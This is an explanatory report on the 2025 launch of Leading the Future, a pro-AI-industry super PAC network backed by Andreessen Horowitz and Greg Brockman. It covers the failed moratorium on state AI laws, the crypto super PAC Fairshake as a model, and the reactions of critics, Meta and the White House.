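# The founding and launch of Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network

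## The failed moratorium on state AI laws and the crypto industry's example

Leading the Future is a US network of political committees and nonprofits that works to elect candidates friendly to the artificial intelligence industry and defeat those who favour stricter AI laws. It launched in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and said it had more than $100 million in funding. a16z and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99–1 to drop it from that year's budget bill eight weeks before the launch. The cryptocurrency industry had recently tried to influence Congress through its super PAC, Fairshake, which spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and prominent candidates it opposed lost.

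### Super PACs and 501(c)(4)s

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but may not give to them or coordinate with them. Its spending, mostly on advertising, is legally classed as independent expenditure, meaning spending that expressly supports or opposes a candidate ("vote for Smith") without coordination with any campaign. Super PACs date from 2010, when, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling allowed corporations and unions to pay for such advertising from their own treasuries. An appeals court then held in *SpeechNow* that the government could not limit contributions to committees that make only independent expenditures.

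Individuals, companies and unions may therefore give a super PAC any amount. Foreign nationals, federal contractors and national banks may not contribute, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The FEC collects and publishes the reports of federal political committees, including the names of their donors.

A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that need not disclose its donors to the public. IRS rules let it lobby as its main activity, but it may do election work only as a secondary one. Fairshake paired a 501(c)(4) with a super PAC, and Leading the Future does the same. When the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the FEC report names the nonprofit, but the people who supplied the money can stay anonymous.

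### The state bills

With no federal AI law, state legislators had been writing their own. The Markup (2025) reported nearly 600 draft AI bills in 45 states that year by mid-May, citing a count from the Transparency Coalition, which tracks such bills and favours regulation. Existing state laws dealt largely with particular harms. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) lists curbs on deepfakes, protections for artists and bans on algorithmic discrimination.

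A smaller group of bills covered the companies that build the most powerful models. New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores, passed both chambers in June 2025. It would have made New York the first state to require developers to write safety plans for preventing their systems from enabling threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Developers would also have had to test their models and assess the risks, or face legal liability. In early August, the bill was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, and a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator were backing a lobbying campaign for a veto.

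California had nearly enacted a similar law a year earlier. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after pressure from the industry and from prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents.

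a16z objected to the kind of rule as much as to the number of rules. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, an a16z podcast from the autumn of 2025, the firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud or civil rights violations, and leave the development of models alone. Start-ups often have no general counsel or policy staff to handle compliance. Perault was not reassured by the argument, which he had heard often, that SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were aimed at the makers of the most powerful models and would have left most start-ups untouched. In his view, supporters of a rule that "just applies to three or five companies" assume that only a few firms will ever build frontier models, and a16z invests in the hope that more will.

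### The ten-year ban in the House

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) explains that it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress normally preempts by replacing state rules with a national one, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. The 2025 proposal (hereafter "the moratorium") contained no national rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, saw this as a source of confusion throughout the debate, because arguments for ordinary preemption did not apply to a bar on state enforcement with nothing in its place.

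The idea came from Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* gives the fullest history of what followed. Early in 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI policy, and several companies asked for preemption, though most wanted some federal policy to go with it. OpenAI suggested a national framework that would be "purely voluntary". Google wanted a unified framework for frontier models, and a16z wanted a federal law preempting state restrictions on model development. Even Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who became a leading advocate of the moratorium, had said in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

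Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put the moratorium into the committee's part of the budget bill, and the committee approved it on 14 May by 30 votes to 24, along party lines. The text, reproduced by the law firm DLA Piper, barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. A late change exempted laws that carry a criminal penalty. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that the full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

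### The Senate rewrites it

Republicans were moving the budget bill by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The Byrd Rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget from such bills, and a plain ban on state AI laws looked certain to break it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal funding. His version of 5 June made compliance a condition for a share of $500 million in new grants under BEAD, the federal programme that extends broadband to places without it.

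The Senate parliamentarian allowed the provision, which surprised lobbyists on both sides. She reopened the ruling days later, and the text changed again. By then the moratorium had become a "temporary pause" in the wording that Axios (2025) saw. Under the revised text, a state could refuse the new money and keep its AI laws, but a state that took any of it also risked its share of BEAD, the existing $42.5 billion broadband fund. Poorer and more rural states, many of them Republican, had the most reason to accept. Montana's BEAD allotment equalled 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's equalled 0.3 percent.

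### Who wanted it and who did not

Supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies while China caught up. Fred Humphries of Microsoft warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". The National Venture Capital Association offered "strong support" in a letter of 26 June (NVCA (2025)), arguing that AI needs a stable policy environment. The US Chamber of Commerce, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, also supported the moratorium. So did at least one Democrat, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed a broad state AI law the year before. His spokesman told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Polis wanted Congress to have time for "a true 50-state solution".

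The two firms that later figured in Leading the Future's launch, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, sided with the moratorium's supporters, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Their public positions differed. Marc Andreessen shared posts urging senators to keep the provision. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, endorsed preemption in general terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a patchwork of state laws "would probably be a real mess" but maintained that some regulation was necessary. Among the large developers, Anthropic dissented, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

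The severity of the patchwork is open to dispute. *Obsolete* challenged the moratorium's supporters to name two state AI laws where obeying one means breaking the other. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, one of the most vocal supporters, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but produced no such pair. Complying with different definitions does cost money, which is a real argument for a single national standard but a weaker one for having no standard.

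Nearly all Democrats opposed the measure. In *AI Civil Rights Act*, a floor speech of 3 June, Senator Jeff Merkley (2025) objected that Republicans were stopping states from regulating AI while having no plan of their own for the risks. Republican opposition was decisive, and it had two sources. Senators such as Josh Hawley of Missouri distrusted the big technology companies and saw the measure as a favour to them. Others, such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, were defending the right of states to legislate and, in many cases, laws they had signed. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties publicly opposed the provision.

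Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee belonged to both camps. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she did not want it suspended. She was not against preemption as such. According to her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she objected that Congress had not yet passed the federal protections that would make state ones unnecessary.

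### The deal and the vote

On the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to a compromise. It cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded that this condition could undo the exemptions. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, called the deal "just another giveaway to tech companies". Blackburn withdrew from the deal and offered an amendment with Cantwell to strike the whole provision.

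The Senate adopted that amendment, number 2814, at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July 2025. The vote was 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina the only senator against, according to the log of the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025). At noon the Senate passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, and President Trump signed it on 4 July.

The vote count makes the opposition look more complete than it was. MeriTalk noted that Cruz himself voted to strike the provision he had spent a month defending. He probably had not changed his mind. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, his side was going to lose, and its members had little reason to go on record for an unpopular provision. A better measure of the resistance is the number of Republican senators who had voiced doubts a week earlier. Bloomberg Government put it at four or more, which was enough to defeat the provision with every Democrat opposed.

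### Fairshake in 2024

By then, the crypto industry had shown what a technology lobby could do with election money. The super PAC Fairshake got most of its funds from a16z and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple. Together, the industry's super PACs spent over $130 million on the 2024 general elections, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. They concentrated the money on a limited number of races, and their ads seldom mentioned cryptocurrency.

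Fairshake became known for two of those races. In California, it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman who lost the Senate primary. In Ohio, it opposed Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator sceptical of crypto. By August 2024 it had bought $12 million of advertising for his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, and it later bought more. The Ohio purchase angered one of Fairshake's donors, the investor Ron Conway, who also gives heavily to Democrats. It came just before Conway was due to meet Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, to discuss legislation the industry wanted, and Conway broke with the group, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025).

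But Fairshake supported candidates from both parties. The crypto super PACs backed Democrats Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who won Senate seats that year and later voted for a landmark crypto bill.

Fairshake's spending and the election results are documented, but the effect of one on the other has to be inferred, and the evidence is stronger in some races than in others. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven, so the ads may have decided the race, but any Democrat would have struggled there. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote only that Fairshake "played a role" in his defeat. Porter finished a distant third behind Adam Schiff and the Republican Steve Garvey, and $10 million is unlikely to account for a gap of that size. The votes of Slotkin and Gallego do not show that the money influenced them, since a group of this kind picks candidates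 who already lean its way. Even without proof that the spending had worked, other politicians could see that opposing the industry might bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, and that supporting it might bring help, whichever party they belonged to.

### From a lost vote to an election fund

The crypto industry's example suggested that the AI industry could respond to a lost vote in Congress by changing who sits there. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at a16z, a major donor to Leading the Future, said on the firm's podcast that the moratorium failed above all because "the industry was just not organized well enough". McCune said its supporters needed to explain themselves better in public and agree among themselves, but that "probably the most important" need was for political tools, and that this was "part of the reason" for the firm's donation.

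McCune was speaking after the launch, and it is easier for a lobbyist to blame poor organisation than to concede that the proposal was bad. The firm had also softened its position on the proposal. McCune doubted that a16z would "completely agree" with barring all state AI law for ten years, and said that critics had misread the text as doing so. Their reading had some basis, since the House version covered "any law or regulation", though it exempted criminal laws and Cruz's later version exempted general laws that merely touch on AI. McCune's account explains only a16z's donation, not why Brockman or the other donors gave.

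The link to Fairshake is also partly a matter of record. The same firm was a leading donor to both groups, and Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman, became one of Leading the Future's two heads. The *Wall Street Journal* interpreted crypto's success as having "emboldened" the AI donors. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* repeated that interpretation, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) took the same view some months later. It is plausible, but the eight weeks between the Senate vote and the launch do not prove it. The companies also continued ordinary lobbying. Four days before news of the network broke, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and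 Congress to block state rules.

Seats in Congress mattered because the real margin had been narrow. By McCune's account, no Democrat would vote for a Republican budget bill, so "one or two Republican senators" could block any provision in it. According to a July commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the moratorium could be revived through another reconciliation bill or a bipartisan compromise, but neither was likely soon, with the midterm elections approaching. The industry would need a few more dependable Republicans to pass it through reconciliation, or Democratic votes for a compromise.

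## What was announced in August 2025, by whom and with what aims

Leading the Future sought those votes in both parties. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the launch followed talks between Collin McCune of a16z and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Both men had experience with the crypto industry's model, Fairshake, which McCune's firm had helped to fund. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Lehane, a Democratic operative who once worked in the Clinton White House, set up Fairshake before he joined OpenAI in 2024 and also had a say in the creation of Leading the Future.

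The Leading the Future committee dates from 15 August 2025, the first day covered by its initial financial report to the FEC, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). The first contributions, from a16z and the AI search company Perplexity, arrived a week later. On Monday 25 August the *Journal* published its exclusive and the group issued a press release. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025), published at 4:15 that afternoon, Washington time, quoted the release. Georgia CEO, a regional business news site, reprinted the full text as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025).

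### The backers

In the release, the group named Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale and Perplexity as supporters. Conway runs the investment firm SV Angel. Lonsdale co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir and invests through 8VC. The group did not state how much each supporter had committed. It said a total of more than $100 million was "already committed", meaning promised rather than received, and that it expected other firms and individuals to join within weeks.

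The release opened by announcing "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators", but Perplexity was the only AI company listed, alongside investors and a married couple. None of the companies that build the most powerful models was listed.

Conway, who had given Fairshake $500,000, had broken with it a year before over its advertising against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024) quotes his email to fellow donors, in which he called the spending a "slap in the face" to Chuck Schumer and to himself, asked "How shortsighted and stupid can you possibly be?" and said he was finished with the group because they did not share his values. Seeing him listed beside a16z again, Moore concluded that he had "mended fences" with the firm's founders. His return helped the new group's claim to be bipartisan, since he had endorsed Kamala Harris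 in 2024. But the quarrel had also shown how easily such a fund can lose a party's donors by attacking its candidates.

### Brockman's money and OpenAI's role

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife gave as individuals, and OpenAI was not a named donor. The FEC report records a separate personal contribution from each of them. The release gave Conway's and Lonsdale's firms in brackets after their names but listed no company for the Brockmans. The summary above Moore's article listed OpenAI among the funders, although the article correctly named Brockman.

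In 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, "We have not made donations to any super PACs," and added that employees who donate to political groups or advise them speak for themselves. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* quotes the same statement as saying that OpenAI does not direct the group "or have visibility into their operations".

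Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* says that account is incomplete. OpenAI's statement left out that Lehane was one of several people who advised on creating the super PAC, its partisan affiliates and its nonprofit. Lapowsky, who also wrote for Transformer, cites a report in The Information that Lehane still "provides informal advice" to the group. Transformer is not a neutral party, as its publisher has taken money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

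The FEC report shows no donations from OpenAI, which fits the company's claim. Its claim to have no view of the group's operations is harder to accept if Lehane was advising the group, even in a personal capacity, because political strategy is his job at OpenAI. Brockman has described his political spending as serving OpenAI's mission. The money was his and his wife's, but some of the people behind the network also run OpenAI's politics.

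### A Republican and a Democrat in charge

Zac Moffatt, the Republican of the two leaders, is chief executive of Targeted Victory, a digital consultancy he founded in 2009. He was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. According to the release, his firm has raised over $2 billion online for its clients, who include more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress.

Josh Vlasto is a Democrat and a partner in the communications firm Bamberger & Vlasto. He was Schumer's press secretary and later chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. He had also been a spokesman for Fairshake since 2023, a job missing from his biography in the release. He held that job when Fairshake's Ohio advertising angered Conway on Schumer's behalf.

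The group called itself "bipartisan" but did not explain why it had picked one leader from each party. The reasons were probably practical. American political consultants usually work for one party, and candidates, donors and pollsters on the other side have little reason to trust them. Leading the Future planned to spend in primaries as well as general elections, and a career Republican consultant is poorly placed to choose among Democrats. The group also had reason to seek support from both parties in Congress, since preemption would need some Democratic votes in the Senate unless it passed through a budget bill.

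### The stated mission

The group said its mission was to keep the United States "the global leader in AI". It planned to promote an agenda in Washington and the states and to become the industry's "political and policy center of gravity". It would support policies that "unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI" and oppose policies that "stifle innovation", hand China the lead in AI or slow the spread of the technology's benefits. It would also oppose "those who support that agenda", meaning the politicians who vote for such policies.

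Job creation and a patchwork of state laws, two themes that featured heavily in the news coverage, came from a statement by Moffatt and Vlasto to the *Journal*. The release mentioned neither, though it contained a passage on "broad economic growth for working people". In the statement, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reproduces, they warned of a "vast force" that wanted to "slow down AI deployment", keep American workers from benefiting from US leadership in innovation and job creation, and "erect a patchwork of regulation". They said their network would be "the counterforce going into next year".

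McCune made the fullest case for the project in a statement that CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy* quotes at length. He wrote that AI "isn't hype or science fiction, it's already here", and that it could create jobs and raise productivity in every part of the economy. He also said the country was in a race with China and, with the wrong policies, risked "ceding the future of AI" and, with it, its economic strength and national security. According to the release, millions of developers were building AI tools, hundreds of millions of people were using them each week, and hundreds of billions of dollars a year were going into infrastructure.

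On this view, voters seldom notice the damage from a bad AI law because it consists of products never built and jobs never created. American laws do not slow Chinese developers, and a single ill-judged state law can cause trouble for a company that sells nationwide. If advocates of regulation are already organised, the industry has as much right as they do to seek allies in office.

The leaders also said their goal was "sensible guardrails", not deregulation, according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) says these guardrails would preserve innovation and keep the country competitive with China. It also lists answering the "doomers", people in the technology world who want to regulate AI before it becomes too powerful, among the group's aims. Quiroz-Gutierrez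 names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured researchers, as examples of the other side. The *Journal* expected the group's positions to mostly match those of David Sacks, the White House adviser who had supported the moratorium.

The group wrote on its website, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, that it wanted "enduring infrastructure" in US politics and "not just short-term political wins".

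### What the release left open

The group's case is weakest in its central factual premise, that state AI laws would slow American development enough to matter in a contest with China. In the release, the group offered no evidence for this and named no laws. The words "regulation", "safety" and "preemption" do not appear in the text.

The group also did not define which rules it could accept. It promised to resist efforts that would compromise AI's benefits by "unduly constraining or delaying" development, but did not explain what "unduly" meant. Two readers could both endorse the release while disagreeing about whether the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 are a sensible guardrail or an undue constraint. The phrase "sensible guardrails", used in the interviews, is equally unclear.

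a16z did draw a line, between harmful uses of AI and the development of models. But that was one donor's position, and nothing in the release bound the network or its other backers to it.

The release's vagueness let Conway and Lonsdale support the same group and left the network free to back Republicans and Democrats who would not have agreed on a bill. But a politician who wanted to avoid the network's opposition could not learn from the release which votes would provoke it.

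In October the network created a nonprofit to argue that AI rules should be federal, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. A month later the nonprofit began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), a reprint of a CNBC report. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, spoke of "broad public demand" for "a uniform national approach to AI". This did not settle what the network thought the federal rules should require.

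### The structure and the affiliates

The group announced a network of federal and state super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. The super PACs would make independent expenditures for candidates who shared the group's agenda and against those who did not, in both primaries and general elections. The release included no plan for donations to candidates, which federal super PACs may not make, though several early reports, including those by Quiroz-Gutierrez and SiliconANGLE, mentioned "campaign donations".

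The nonprofits would handle the work between elections. They would develop policy proposals, organise supporters, run "rapid response campaigns" against what the group called misinformation and "anti-innovation narratives", and publish scorecards grading legislators on their record. Moore cites as a precedent Stand With Crypto, founded by the crypto exchange Coinbase, which rated candidates in the same way. Scorecards could also make up for some of the release's vagueness, because the group would have to decide how legislators should have voted in order to grade them.

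On 25 August none of the affiliates had a public name. The main ones took shape over the next four months.

| Body | Type | Role | First reported money from Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | Nonprofit | Advertising on AI policy | $500,000 on 9 October 2025 |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Democratic primaries | $5 million on 15 December 2025 |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Republican primaries | $5 million on 15 December 2025 |

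Leading the Future reported no independent expenditures in 2025. Apart from running costs, it gave money only to these three bodies. It paid Think Big and American Mission equal sums on the same day, which closely followed the bipartisan plan. Separate committees also have an advantage in a primary, though the group did not give this as its reason for using them. Federal law requires a super PAC to identify itself in its advertisements, and Republican primary voters may respond better to a committee that supports only Republicans than to one that also helps Democrats.

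Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising between late October and the spring. Moffatt and Vlasto told Axios that the group would "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities" and challenge "misinformation" from "ideological groups". The $500,000 from Leading the Future would have covered at most 5% of that budget. Unless the super PAC gave much more in 2026, most of the money had to come from other donors, whom the nonprofit does not have to name.

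The network kept growing. In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, and another $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists a later super PAC, Building the Future, whose only recorded spending by 1 December 2026 was $2.51 million supporting one Republican, Darline Graham.

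### The first four states

Leading the Future planned to begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio in 2025 and to expand across the country in 2026. It did not say why it chose those four states.

The inference is strong for New York and California. New York had the RAISE Act pending and California had SB 53, both of which covered the largest AI developers. Both states are large enough for their laws to influence other states. Lapowsky recounts that Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December only after rewriting it to resemble SB 53, which California had already adopted. The network's first declared target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, who was running for Congress.

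The choice of Illinois and Ohio is harder to explain. Illinois votes in March, earlier than most states, so the network could have tested its methods there before the main primary season. It later spent more than $1 million each on two Democratic House candidates in Illinois, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean. Ohio was the only one of the four states where Republicans controlled the government, so a group that called itself bipartisan may have wanted it for balance. Fairshake had also opposed Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and Vlasto would have known the state from that campaign.

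## How the press, critics, the White House and rival groups responded in 2025

### The first week's coverage

Most early reports relied on the *Journal*'s exclusive and the group's press release, but outlets framed the launch differently. The *Journal* presented it as an industry protecting itself, under the headline "Silicon Valley Launches Pro-AI PACs to Defend Industry in Midterm Elections". Bloomberg Law treated it as a further step in the tech industry's involvement in politics under Trump.

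The Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025) said the backers wanted to "quash a philosophical debate" over whether AI might overpower humanity, and to sideline the "doomers" who take that risk seriously. Leading the Future had not described its purpose that way, though it had promised to counter "anti-innovation narratives". Vlasto told the Post that the group could repeat Fairshake's success in Washington for what he considered the optimistic side of the AI industry.

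The Post also reported details missing from the release. An unnamed person familiar with the group's development said it would concentrate on states whose bills seemed to follow the doomers' thinking or to slow AI down, and would target counties that restrict building AI infrastructure. Local fights over data centres are usually about power, water and land, so the debate about human survival explains only part of that plan.

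The *New York Times* combined Leading the Future's money with that of a new committee from Meta, the owner of Facebook, for a total of up to $200 million. Telecomlive's *Rise of AI lobby in Silicon Valley*, a short news digest that gives the same figure, divides Leading the Future's share into $50 million from a16z and $50 million from the Brockmans. If that is right, one firm and one couple had promised nearly all of the group's first $100 million. Meta had announced only "tens of millions", so the combined total would reach $200 million only if Meta spent close to $100 million.

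Moore wrote in *Sludge* that Leading the Future was plainly "running the crypto industry playbook", and Quiroz-Gutierrez made the same comparison in *Fortune*. The Post noted two differences. Leading the Future planned to work in the states as well as in Congress, and AI companies had not faced the regulatory obstacles that once held back crypto firms. Crypto companies had wanted Congress to pass a law that settled their legal position, but AI companies could already sell their products and mainly wanted to prevent new restrictions.

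Garfinkle (2025), in *Recap*, a *Fortune* newsletter, found the launch unsurprising and its $100 million small beside the billions that a16z manages and OpenAI has raised. But that is a lot of money in congressional races, where Fairshake had become known for spending $10 million against one candidate. The backers could also easily afford another $100 million.

### Meta's own super PAC

Meta confirmed its plan for a California super PAC on 26 August, the day after Leading the Future's launch. The group, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, would support state candidates of either party who favoured lighter regulation of AI. A Meta spokesperson warned that the state's regulatory environment "could stifle innovation, block AI progress" and end California's lead in technology, according to *Meta to back pro-AI candidates in California* (2025), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post.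 The company pointed to more than 50 AI bills introduced in the state that year. As an example of what worried Meta, AFP cited a law, due to take effect in January, that would require large developers to disclose summaries of their training data, offer free tools for detecting AI content and label what their systems generate.

Meta stayed out of Leading the Future, which pooled money from several donors for use in Washington and the states. It was instead the sole donor to its own committee, which worked only in California. This made the source of the money obvious. The Decoder's *Meta forms super PAC in California to push AI policies* points out that it also left Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in ultimate control of the money. Critics, including Rick Hasen, an election law scholar at UCLA, argued that Meta could gain an outsized advantage over its competitors by turning corporate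 wealth into political power.

Meta expanded its effort beyond California in September, when it created the American Technology Excellence Project to elect state candidates from both parties and fight "onerous" AI regulation across the country, according to Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation*. Brian Baker, a Republican operative, ran the group with help from a Democratic consulting firm. Meta transferred $45 million to it late that month, according to TechStory, which cites tax filings that Politico obtained.

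Reports differ on a later figure of $65 million. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*, citing the *New York Times*, attributes it to two more Meta committees, one for each party, while Fox News describes a single super PAC. Adding the $45 million and the $65 million could therefore count some money twice.

### The critics' case and the group's answers

Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, gave the Post the most quoted criticism of the launch. His organisation campaigns for governments and companies to treat AI as a risk to human survival. Kleinman called the $100 million a "Hail Mary pass", a losing American football team's desperate last throw, intended "to block meaningful guardrails on AI". He thought the industry had turned to elections because it could not get the moratorium through Congress, and predicted the new plan would fail too.

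McCune also traced a16z's donation partly to the moratorium's defeat, which supports the first half of this claim. "Desperate" fits less well, because the group's plans for scorecards, nonprofits and a lasting presence in politics suggest it expected a long contest.

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had helped coordinate opposition to the moratorium, was more worried. He told The Washington Post that Fairshake's tactics could work for AI, because lawmakers "just have to know" that $100 million is waiting to pay for attack ads before they start to worry about speaking up. If he is right, the money can have an effect before anyone spends it, but that effect would be hard to measure because the evidence would be bills that legislators decided not to introduce. An election defeat for Leading the Future would support Kleinman's prediction but would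 not rule out the deterrent effect MacKenzie feared.

The group answered that its opponents were already organised. At the launch, Moffatt and Vlasto had described a "vast force" working to slow AI, and Vlasto told the Post that this camp had spent a decade building a network of think tanks and policy organisations. Marc Andreessen had called the camp's efforts "doomer astroturf", meaning a campaign designed to look like a grassroots movement. These claims had some basis, since many of the groups that warn about advanced AI have ties to effective altruism, a movement that now concentrates largely on such dangers. The defeat of the moratorium also showed that these groups could help organise a coalition. But the industry had its own resources, and a16z alone had spent $2.7 million on lobbying Congress so far that year.

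An organised network also cannot explain all the opposition. The governors and attorneys general who had objected to the moratorium included many conservative Republicans with no connection to effective altruism. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, cited a November poll for the communications firm Edelman in which 32% of Americans were confident about AI and 17% wanted it used more in everyday life. Democrats did well in that month's state elections, and several had campaigned to make companies pay more for the energy their data centres use. Those candidates also ran on the cost of living, so their victories are weak evidence of how voters felt about AI.

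Some of the sharpest complaints came from the right. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because the interests of his main adviser, Sacks, were "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, insisted that states keep the right to make their own AI laws. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said the AI industry "controls this White House".

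Weigel saw a problem for anyone copying Fairshake. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, and the crypto groups could spend heavily without facing strong public feeling about their product. But the AI industry met growing populist anger. When Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target, he welcomed the attention.

Vlasto told Weigel that Bores was serving the effective altruists, and Bores replied that Leading the Future was "searching for a boogeyman". Vlasto also argued more broadly that AI could create jobs and improve health care and education, and asked whether Americans would rather have the United States or China control how the technology affects children, privacy and work. The critics disagreed with the industry about which rules American companies should follow, and few of them proposed giving China that control.

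The group's advertising soon took up some of the critics' concerns. A few days after the interview, its nonprofit arm began arguing in 30-second ads that lawmakers should protect children, jobs and intellectual property through AI standards that let American companies win. This message was more conciliatory than a warning about a "vast force", but viewers could not tell from it how strict the standards would be.

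Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) also objects to spending on this scale, whatever policy it supports, arguing that it affects who can run for office, who wins and how the winners vote. It says a very small group of AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The total includes money from Anthropic, which funded the opposing side. The report also lists OpenAI as a donor. OpenAI says it has never donated to a super PAC, but both statements could be true because the $180 million includes donations to nonprofits.

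### The White House objects

In October 2025 NBC News reported that the White House was angry with Leading the Future. A White House official said the president would not give his blessing to a group run by "Schumer acolytes," a reference to Vlasto's years as Schumer's press secretary. The official warned that donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world" and said the White House was watching who took part.

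These objections were about party politics, not the group's AI policy. In August the *Journal* had expected its positions to match those of Sacks, Trump's adviser, on most questions. But Leading the Future had launched without consulting the White House, and it intended to support some Democrats when they needed only three more seats to win the House. A Democratic majority could block Trump's agenda and investigate his administration. Officials also felt the industry owed the president some loyalty after his AI action plan, his programme to promote AI exports and his faster approval of data centres.

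The network valued a Democrat who would vote for preemption as much as a Republican who would, but the White House saw any Democrat elected to the House as a step toward a Democratic majority, whatever that person thought about AI. These views conflicted most in competitive general elections. In a primary for a safe Democratic seat, the network could help choose the nominee without hurting Republicans.

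The official's description of the group left out Moffatt, its Republican co-leader, and several donors close to Trump. Andreessen advised the president and Lonsdale was a vocal supporter, so the warning was more serious for them than it would have been for Conway, who had backed Harris.

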